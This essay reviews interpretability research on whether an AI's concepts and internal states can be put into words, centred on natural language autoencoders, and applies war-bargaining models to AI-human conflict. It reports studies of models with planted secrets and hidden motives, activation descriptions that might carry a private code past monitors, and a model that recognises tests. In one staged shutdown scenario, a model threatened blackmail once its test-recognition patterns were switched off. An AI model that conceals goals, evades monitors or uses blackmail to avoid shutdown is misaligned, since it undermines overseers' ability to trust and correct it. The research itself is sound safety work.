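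Even if all these criticisms are right, people and AI systems still agree on broad categories, which is enough for many conversations. But disputes are often about finer distinctions. The council and the reservoir system might both recognize a drought, yet disagree about which past drought it resembles, and therefore about when to start rationing.

Similar internal arrangements also don't guarantee shared concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured alignment may come from spurious correlations, and calls for more study of how a system uses its representations in its tasks. Koepke and colleagues cite work showing that networks can behave alike even when their internal arrangements differ. Someone who sees only that two systems make the same choices could therefore miss a difference in their concepts.

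### Translation without a dictionary

Quine's linguist could at least see the rabbit that the speaker was talking about. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate between two text encoders without any matched examples. A text encoder is a network that turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two encoders usually give the same passage unrelated lists. The researchers had a set of embeddings from each encoder, made from different passages, and no record of which embeddings meant the same thing.

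Their method, vec2vec, relies on the shape of each pile. Imagine two maps of a country, each marking a different sample of its houses, with no names and no compass. Someone could still line them up, because the crowded cities and empty mountains fit together in only one way. Jha and colleagues train a translator to find the fit between embeddings. It first converts an embedding into a format that both encoders share, and then into the other encoder's format. Training makes four demands on it:

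1. A second network tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator must learn to fool it. A similar contest makes the two encoders' embeddings indistinguishable in the shared format.
2. An embedding converted into the shared format and straight back must come out almost unchanged.
3. The translation must pass a round-trip test. If $F_1$ translates from the first encoder to the second and $F_2$ translates back, then $F_2(F_1(x))$ must be close to $x$.
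4. Embeddings must keep their relations to each other, so that two similar passages stay similar after translation.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per encoder, drawn from questions and Wikipedia answers. To test it, they translated embeddings of new passages and looked for the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings from the other encoder. The nearest was the correct match for 82 to 100 per cent of passages, depending on the pair of encoders. Some pairs were built on the same underlying model, and their embeddings could be matched almost perfectly without translation. For the other pairs, matching without translation did no better than guessing, so the correct matches depended on the translator.

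A translator can pass the round-trip test and still be consistently wrong, as with Alice and Bob's swapped dictionaries. In a further experiment, the researchers dropped the fourth demand but kept the round trip. For one pair of encoders, the share of correct matches fell from 91 per cent to zero.

The method did much worse on unfamiliar material. Translators between encoders with different underlying models correctly matched between 1 and 60 per cent of medical records. Results also ranged from 0 to 72 per cent when one encoder was CLIP, which was trained on pictures as well as captions, although the test used only text. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

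Even the good results are weak evidence about minds formed in other ways. Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same kind of data and the same training objective. People wrote the passages and had already decided what to call a drought and what to call a dry spell, so the encoders may match because they both learned human categories. The method also needs two sets of embeddings with similar shapes. A creature that had lived a very different life might have no thoughts that correspond to ours about crowded cities.

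*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in networks that predict how an action will change a situation.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. People therefore had much less influence on its concepts than on a language model's. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) asked whether strong players could learn some of these concepts.

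They began with positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to others. They compared its activations along the preferred line with those along the rejected lines, and searched for a pattern that was consistently stronger in the preferred one. Each such pattern was a candidate concept. They kept candidates that looked new compared with human games, and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. (If another network couldn't learn the concept, a person probably wouldn't either.)

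Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried a new set of puzzles. All four did better the second time, though some improved far more than others. This is encouraging, but only four players took part, and practice alone may explain some of the improvement.

The grandmasters also shared a goal with AlphaZero, which was to win, and the rules of chess settle who has won. People in a conflict with an AI system may lack that advantage. A player who learns why AlphaZero gives up a bishop can use the idea to win her own games. If the council learned an equally clever idea from the reservoir system, that idea might save water at the farmers' expense.

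### New words

The concepts the grandmasters learned from examples had no names. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose coining names for such concepts. Ordinary words may poorly describe what a machine has learned, and a new word would let people refer to it repeatedly and precisely.

Researchers can teach a model a new word by adding it to the model's vocabulary with its own list of numbers, then adjusting only those numbers until requests containing the word produce answers with the intended property. Hewitt and his co-authors tried this with words that controlled the length and variety of a model's answers.

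A follow-up later in 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, extended the method to properties such as flattery and incorrect answers. The researchers also asked models to explain the new words. To check an explanation, they put it into the request in place of the word and saw whether the model behaved the same way. Sometimes it did, even when the explanation relied on a word that seemed unrelated to the property to a human reader. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms", and a person who read an explanation containing one would misunderstand the model despite knowing what the word means in English.

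Most of these new words stood for properties people had chosen in advance, so the experiments are better evidence that people can use a new word to control a model than that they can name one of the model's own concepts. A harder test would start with a pattern found inside the model, as Schut and colleagues did, and check whether people who learned a name for that pattern could predict what the model would do next.

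### Correct definitions, wrong use

A familiar word can also hide a difference in concepts. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked language models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to use them. The models nearly always defined the concepts correctly, but were much less reliable when asked to recognise examples, write their own or edit a text to fit the concept. One model correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

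Mancoridis and her colleagues argue that a teacher can test a concept with a few questions because people tend to misunderstand it in familiar ways. Someone who can explain a rhyme scheme, for example, can usually follow one. If a model goes wrong in ways that people don't, a good exam result doesn't show that it has grasped the concept.

One possible reply is that people also fail to apply definitions they know. Another is that some of the errors may not involve concepts. A language model works with tokens rather than sounds, so it may define rhyme correctly and still pick a bad one. The study also tested older models, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to the much stronger systems of late 2026.

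The study still suggests that anyone making an agreement with a machine should test how it applies the terms. Even if the reservoir system can recite the council's definition of "safe", the council should give it twenty invented weeks of weather and ask which ones are safe. Some should be unlike any in the records, since the council and the system may agree about ordinary weeks even if they mean different things by "safe".

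### Could some concepts have no human equivalent?

All these methods rest on the assumption that people could grasp a machine's concept if someone presented it well enough. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) question this in *Xeno-Interpretability*, arguing that a language model may use "xeno-representations", distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Even if researchers had full access to the model's internal state, and the model tried to report everything relevant, there might be no equivalent human concept for it to report. The model could still describe what triggers the distinction and what changes when someone alters it, but that description would not necessarily translate the distinction into human concepts.

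They imagine a feature inside a model that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. People might call all of these "broken expectations", but the model might be tracking something more exact.

Pierucci and colleagues support their claim with an argument about infinite sets. They treat a property of a network as a set of its possible internal states. The property "thinking about Paris", for example, is the set of all states in which the network is doing so. People describe properties with finite strings of symbols, and all such strings could be put in one endless list. If there are infinitely many internal states, Cantor's theorem implies that the sets of states can't all fit in such a list:

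$$|\mathcal{D}|\le|\mathbb{N}|<|\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})|$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of properties that finite descriptions can pick out, $\mathbb{N}$ is the set of counting numbers, and $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$ is the collection of all sets of internal states. So some properties have no description. A real computer has only a finite number $N$ of states, and therefore $2^N$ properties. Each has a description in principle, but it may be too long for anyone to use.

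This proves very little about concepts. A thermometer with a continuous scale also has more sets of temperatures than anyone could describe, but that doesn't show that it has alien thoughts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these sets have no meaning for the network. They say experiments are needed to find out whether trained models use any distinctions that people can't grasp. They report no experiments of their own and describe their examples of xeno-representations as hypothetical.

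Their better argument is that researchers search in ways that favor familiar concepts. Most methods begin with a human concept, such as deception or refusal, and look for something in the model that corresponds to it. Even when researchers start without a label, they often judge a discovery by whether they can give it one. So the many familiar concepts they have found in language models don't show that the models' other concepts are familiar too. Convergence between models wouldn't show this either, since two models could converge on a distinction that people have no concept for.

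Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers first find a pattern in a model that recurs in many contexts, then check that altering it reliably changes what the model does, and only then try to describe it. The pattern would be a candidate for a concept people lack if it and its effects stayed stable while every description of it remained weak or kept changing. Their closest existing evidence is older research on programs that learn to cooperate. In one study they cite, the programs developed a code that worked almost perfectly but was hard for people to interpret. In another, programs that began with human language drifted away from it when the reward depended only on the task. But a code people can't read can still refer to ordinary things, as wartime ciphers did.

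Even a good candidate might be learnable. Russian speakers must choose between separate words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can see the difference although "blue" covers both. The grandmasters learned ideas from AlphaZero that they had no names for. Pierucci and colleagues hope that people will come to understand some unfamiliar representations, and they don't claim that such representations must stay unknowable. But Nagel's nine-year-olds would not understand general relativity however patiently someone explained it, and nobody knows how many machine concepts adults would be equally unable to understand.

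People may not need to understand a concept fully to avoid some conflicts over it. If the reservoir's operators noticed that an unnamed pattern always appeared before the system closed the gates, they could watch for it and warn the farmers. But they would know only what the pattern had done so far. To judge what it might do in a drought worse than any on record, they would want to know what it represents. Methods such as natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into words and then try to rebuild the activation from those words, give researchers one way to estimate how much of the activation the words capture.

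## How well can an AI model's internal states be put into words?

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. An activation is a list of numbers with no known correct description, so researchers can't check a proposed description against one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead measured how closely the activation rebuilt from a description matched the original.

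### How the round trip works

An NLA begins with three copies of one language model. The target is the model that researchers want to understand, and its weights stay fixed. The other two copies, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, change during training. A single round trip goes like this:

1. The target reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one token. In the main experiments they took it from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
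2. The verbalizer receives a fixed request to describe an activation. At one place in the request, the researchers insert the activation itself where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer answers with a few short passages of English.
3. The reconstructor reads only those passages and computes a list of numbers, which should match the original activation.

Training tries to make the mismatch, called the loss, as small as possible:

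$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

$h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild $h$ from $z$. The double bars with the small 2 mean subtracting one list of numbers from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many activations and descriptions.

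Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report their results as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from guessing the average activation $\bar h$ every time:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2\right]}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that learned nothing from the descriptions would score about 0.

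A plain copy of the target writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers gave both the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the target's activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the answer. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so the verbalizer learned to write from Claude's guesses.

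After the warm start, the verbalizer wrote descriptions, and training made it more likely to write the kind that led to good reconstructions. The reconstructor kept adjusting to the verbalizer's latest descriptions. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from its warm-start style. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an openly available model, the trial-and-error stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer also generates hundreds of tokens about every activation, so researchers can't use it on every token of a long conversation.

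### Why a good score doesn't require a true description

The loss compares the original activation with the reconstructed one, so the description affects it only by changing the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require the description to be readable, or even related to what the activation contains. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Tuesday" whenever the text was about Monday, and the reconstructor learned to treat "Tuesday" as Monday. The reconstructor would still recover the activation perfectly, as with Alice and Bob's swapped dictionaries.

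The verbalizer's descriptions could also carry information in a private code, such as an odd choice of words or an unusual order of sentences. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the FVE rose. To look for a code in the finished NLAs, the researchers shuffled the passages, paraphrased them or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. None of these changes reduced accuracy much, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, got a similar result by having an unrelated model reword the descriptions. The rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent of the way towards the reconstruction from a different activation's description.

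So the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meanings of words, which is good for human readers. But these tests can't detect a consistent falsehood. If the reconstructor took "Tuesday" to mean Monday, it could take the French word for Tuesday to mean Monday too.

### Evidence from outside the round trip

Better evidence comes from using a description to predict something else and checking the prediction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break contained "rabbit" many times, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

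To test this, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other. The difference, $\Delta$, is a direction that leads from the rabbit plan towards a mouse plan. They added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

$$h\rightarrow h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

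The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

A stricter version of the test failed on Opus 4.6. The researchers replaced the activation with the one that the reconstructor built from the edited description, instead of pushing it, and the model didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning rhymes. The failure on Opus 4.6 may mean that its plan is spread over other layers and tokens, or that the rebuilt activation left out too much.

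Another experiment makes it less likely that the edit simply planted the word "mouse" and made the model more likely to write it anywhere. The model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and pushed the activation at a single token in the corresponding direction. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push, although the edit hadn't supplied the answer. But the set-up was fragile, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it on the version of the model that Anthropic offers to the public.

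The language-switching case may be the most convincing because it led to a discovery outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions named the coming language well before the switch and hardly ever named any other foreign language.

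The model seemed to keep representing the user as "really" a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a message translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. A description that helped the reconstructor but had no bearing on the model's behaviour would probably not have led them to these examples.

Researchers can also test an NLA on a model in which they have planted a secret. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues used models trained to conceal a particular word. They had an NLA describe how each model's activations differed from those of the original model. For most of the models, the description revealed the word.

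A planted motive was harder to find than a planted word. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement for general readers, describes a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without seeing the training data, an AI auditor worked out the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3 per cent of the time without one.

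### Invented details

The descriptions that revealed the rabbit also contained invented details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text the model had read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such errors by having Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text.

The descriptions were right about themes more often than about specifics. When the text was about Korean historical records, for example, a description might get the dynasty right but name a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims repeated across the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent evidence before relying on a finding.

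This advice makes an NLA less useful in a dispute over details. Suppose the council had an NLA for the reservoir system, and one description mentioned a plan to cut the farms' water on 3 August. The council would have good reason to ask about cuts to the farms, especially if other descriptions also mentioned them, but little reason to believe the date.

The reconstructor helps somewhat in telling true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim that was close to the subject hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, and both patterns were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. With training, the FVE rose and the descriptions got better at revealing facts that the researchers knew the activations should contain, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly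 the same.

### Starting from false descriptions

If descriptions don't have to be true to achieve a low loss, an NLA that learns from false ones might do nearly as well as one that learns from sensible guesses. Researchers tested this in the summer of 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's published code and changing only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

In a mild version, the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" was added to every description. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, then dropped it completely within the first 12 per cent of the trial-and-error stage. Because the sentence never changed, it took up space without giving the reconstructor any information, and training removed it for that reason, not because it was false.

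In the severe version, the researchers told Claude to write only false statements that were still related to the text. For example, when given an advertisement for a workshop on a Latin American textile art, Claude described a craft that began in Portuguese fishing villages. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the finished NLAs' claims against the texts. The researchers called claims that matched the text "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody knows exactly what the model computes.

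| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after all training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start came to reconstruct almost as well as the normal NLA, but 99.3 per cent of its claims were still implausible. The normal NLA's claims became less plausible as its reconstructions improved. The FVE scores alone, 0.70 and 0.68, do not show that one NLA was roughly ten times as likely as the other to make a plausible claim.

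The researchers suggest two explanations, which could both be right. The first is that a few true words may carry most of the information. Even when Claude made up everything else, it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and the NLA with the false start learned to do the same. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only the final paragraph of each of Claude's normal descriptions, which describes the last token, and still reached an FVE of 0.67.

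The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If a verbalizer tends to write about dogs when the text is a recipe for bread, the reconstructor can learn that "dogs" means bread. The description would still mislead a person who read it.

There are good reasons not to apply these figures to Anthropic's own NLAs. Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, the researchers trained on a fifth as many documents as Anthropic did for the same model, and an AI judge can make mistakes. Anthropic also doesn't begin training its NLAs on deliberate lies. About 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were right, compared with 28 per cent of its claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of its claims about details. But its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of either small NLA, so a higher FVE can't be a reliable sign of a more truthful NLA, at least when comparing different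 models.

### Picking out a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the score can miss errors about what an activation does, because a description can contain enough information to pick out the activation and still be wrong about its function. Similarly, a witness can describe a suspect's shirt well enough for the police to find him in a crowd without knowing anything about what he did.

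An NLA description might have two clauses, the first saying that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first clause. If so, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt activation. A clause raises the score by moving the reconstruction closer to the original, whether or not the clause is true.

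Denamganaï's experiment partly tests this idea. He used one published NLA and its reconstructor to see which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. When the alternative described an activation from another conversation, the correct description fitted better in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent copy of the correct description with one claim falsified, the correct one fitted better only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance given the standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

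In this experiment, Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's own descriptions were true. They often contain invented details, so some of his contests may have been between two false descriptions. He also tested only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about the model's plans or beliefs would be more valuable to an overseer.

The rabbit experiment seems to count against Šekrst and Geld. Changing a few words in a description changed the model's rhyme, so the words must have had something to do with what the activation did. Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence came from intervening on the model, not from the reconstruction score. The word "mouse" led the reconstructor to a different activation, but the researchers learned what that difference did only when they applied it to the model and read the next line.

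This reply is sound, but the experiment is still evidence for the description itself. Someone who read the word "rabbit" as a plan would have predicted that changing it would change the rhyme, and would have been right about half the time. Šekrst and Geld's argument shows that a good score doesn't guarantee that a description is correct, but not that descriptions are usually wrong about what activations do. They accept that NLAs are a good source of hypotheses.

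They regard intervention, in which researchers change an internal state and watch what the model does, as the proper check. In their example, from earlier research on Haiku 3.5, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and researchers traced the answer through an internal pattern for Texas. When they replaced that pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should have changed nothing if the pattern had played no part in the answer. Unlike Quine's rival manuals, rival descriptions of an activation can lead to different predictions, which researchers can test by intervening.

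Even after one successful intervention, an activation can be described in several ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the reward experiment as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about rewards. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might represent the instructions, or a tendency to produce a certain kind of answer. More interventions could rule some of these out. For example, if the activation represents what earns a reward, altering it should also change how the model answers a question about the reward.

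Šekrst and Geld propose a routine check for any clause about what an activation does. Researchers would edit the clause and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the clause, and they should mark it as unverified. If it does, they can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. Failed steering wouldn't prove the clause false. The rabbit edit failed about half the time, perhaps because the plan also existed somewhere else.

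As further precautions, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately and compares the usual score with one from an independent reconstructor, which wasn't trained alongside the verbalizer and so can't have adapted to it.

Descriptions of a model's internal states are hardest to check when researchers have no independent record to compare them with. Anthropic tests its models in staged scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. On a well-known set of programming problems, NLA descriptions suggested that Claude represented the situation as a test in 26 per cent of cases, compared with less than 1 per cent in ordinary use. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more natural, the figure usually fell. Šekrst and Geld point out that activations that merely registered artificial wording would produce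 the same pattern. They conclude that Anthropic's advice to confirm descriptions by other means is hardest to follow for hidden goals and deception, the problems for which such a tool is most needed.

### What a model can report about itself

An NLA's verbalizer reads the target model's activation from outside. Researchers can also ask which parts of an activation the model could put into words itself. The model may be unable to express some information even when people have the concepts needed to describe it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models trained to misbehave when they see a secret trigger. Such a model may be unable to state the trigger, even though other tools can detect it.

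Gurnee and colleagues studied this in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for internal patterns that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either at once or later. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

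which measures how a tiny change to the activation at token $t$ affects the last layer's activation at that token and later ones ($t'$). They averaged this over a thousand texts, so that it would reflect what the model could say in general and not what it happened to say in one place. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for each token, gave them one pattern for every token in the model's vocabulary. They call the part of an activation that a small number of these patterns can make up the J-space.

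Typically, about 25 patterns in the J-space were active at once, and together they never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Yet they strongly influenced what the model reported. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and name it, the pattern for "soccer" was strong just before the answer. After they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby".

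They also recorded the model's representations of various concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping it for another concept's inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in only 5 per cent of trials, even though the researchers made the two changes equally large.

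This small share doesn't conflict with the FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 for NLAs. The J-space figure comes from adding up a couple of dozen fixed patterns, while an NLA's reconstructor is a large network that can combine hundreds of words in complicated ways. An NLA might therefore describe things that the target couldn't report if asked, but those descriptions are harder to check.

Experiments on the J-space supply some of the intervention evidence about tests that Šekrst and Geld wanted. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, and patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This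 is better evidence than a description alone that something like recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. But it concerns a different model and tool, so it doesn't show that the NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6 were right.

A true report can also leave out information that guides the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so it was relying on information about the language that the swap hadn't changed. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete account of the computation that produces its answer.

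The method may exaggerate how much of the model's internal state can't be put into words. Each J-space pattern stands for one token, so the method can miss an idea that takes several tokens to express. The researchers also found that much of what lay outside the J-space handled low-level tasks such as grammar, which would rarely matter in a dispute. The finding that the rest of the representation had so little effect on the model's reports is more informative than the finding that the patterns affected them, because the researchers defined the patterns by their effect on the model's words.

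In another experiment, Claude continued a passage with lines of roughly equal length, breaking its own lines at about the right width. This required keeping track of line length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space until the researchers asked how long the lines were. Claude then answered "46". Swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65", but the same kind of swap did not affect where Claude broke its lines.

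The reservoir system might close its gates in the same automatic way and produce an explanation only if the council asked for one. The explanation could be correct, as Claude's count was, but changing whatever produced it might not change how the system operates the gates.

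## Which conflicts does better understanding prevent?

Even if the council could find out exactly what the reservoir system was doing and why, the two might still want different things. The strongest argument that understanding prevents conflict accepts this. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so even bitter opponents would do better to agree on roughly the division that a fight would have produced. If they fight anyway, something must have stopped them from finding or trusting such a deal, and often it is a mistaken belief about each other.

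The argument comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) objected that many accounts of war explain why each side expected to gain by fighting, but not why the two sides didn't settle beforehand, when both knew that war would harm them both.

### A deal both sides prefer

Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies Fearon's model to people and AI systems. In the version he uses, A and B dispute a prize worth 1. War destroys a share $d$ of it, and the winner takes the rest. If A wins with probability $p$, war is worth $p(1-d)$ to A and $(1-p)(1-d)$ to B. Both sides therefore prefer peace to war whenever A's share $x$ lies between these limits:

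$$p(1-d)<x<1-(1-p)(1-d)$$

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is always $d$, the share that war would destroy. With $p=0.5$ and $d=0.2$, A accepts any share above 0.4 and B concedes up to 0.6.

This works even if A and B don't share a goal, since each only has to prefer more of the prize to less. If a struggle over the gates would wreck pumps that both the council and the reservoir system need, some schedule for opening the gates would suit both better than the struggle. The model assumes that they can divide the prize, that neither enjoys gambling, and that both would keep the deal.

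Now suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.3. A demands $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. B concedes at most $1-0.7\times0.8=0.44$, so no deal exists. More generally, let $a$ be A's estimate of its own chance and $b$ be B's estimate of A's chance. There is no deal when A demands more than B will concede:

$$a(1-d)>1-(1-b)(1-d)$$

The right-hand side equals $b(1-d)+d$. Subtracting $b(1-d)$ from both sides and dividing by $1-d$ gives

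$$a-b>\frac{d}{1-d}$$

With $d=0.2$, the limit is 0.25, and A and B are 0.5 apart. If they shared some of what they knew and narrowed the gap to 0.2, a deal would become possible again, although they would still disagree. The more destructive the war would be, the wider the gap can be without ruling out a deal. If war would destroy half the prize or more, a deal is possible however wide the gap, because even a side that is certain to win expects no more than half the prize from fighting.

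### Misjudging what the other side will accept

War can also break out when both sides agree about who would win. Fearon describes a case in which A takes part of a disputed prize and B must either accept the loss or fight. If A doesn't know how much B cares about the prize, it may take more than B will accept. On one common account, North Korea misjudged how willing the United States was to defend South Korea.

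In Fearon's version of the model, each side suffers its own harm from fighting, measured as a share of the prize. Suppose each side is equally likely to win and the harm to A is 0.1. The harm to B is 0.1 if B is determined to keep its share and 0.4 if it isn't, and A thinks the two are equally likely. A determined B will let A have up to 0.6 without fighting, and a less determined B will let A have up to 0.9. If A takes 0.6, B won't fight. If A takes 0.9, half the time B accepts, and otherwise there is a war worth 0.4 to A, so A gets 0.65 on average. A does better by taking the risk, so half the time there is a war.

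If A could read B's mind, it would take 0.6 from a determined B and 0.9 from a less determined one, and there would never be a war. This is the strongest case for the hopeful view, but all the savings from peace go to A. A determined B gets 0.4 whether it fights or settles, and a less determined B gets 0.1. If A would otherwise have been cautious and taken only 0.6, learning that B is less determined would lead it to take another 0.3. Being understood can be bad for the weaker party, which is one reason it may prefer to hide what it wants.

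The example also shows why we can't assume that every misunderstanding will lead to war. A misjudges B's determination in some sense every time, but war follows only half the time. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, generalizes this point by treating his conditions as necessary but not sufficient for war. On this view, explaining a particular war is much like explaining why a coin landed heads.

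### Why they can't just ask

A can't learn how determined B is just by asking. If A took less from those who claimed to be determined, every B would make that claim. Fearon's explanation of war therefore includes both each side's private information and its reason to misrepresent that information.

On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders understood the warning but doubted that the Russians meant it, so a better translation would have made no difference. Three days before the warning, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

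Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own untested army. Fearon argues that Japan might have got a better offer by sharing what it knew. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack to prove Japan's case would have made the plan less likely to work.

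Words are more believable when backed by an action that a bluffer would not risk. A state can, for example, mobilize its army or announce a commitment so publicly that its leaders would suffer politically at home if they backed down. However, such signals can also make war more likely.

How much two sides must reveal to avoid war depends on what each is hiding. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the mathematical research, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) report that if only the costs of fighting are private, a mediator can guarantee peace by proposing to divide the prize in proportion to military strength. In the example above, an even split gives each side 0.5, which is more than either expects from war however determined B is, so neither has to reveal its costs.

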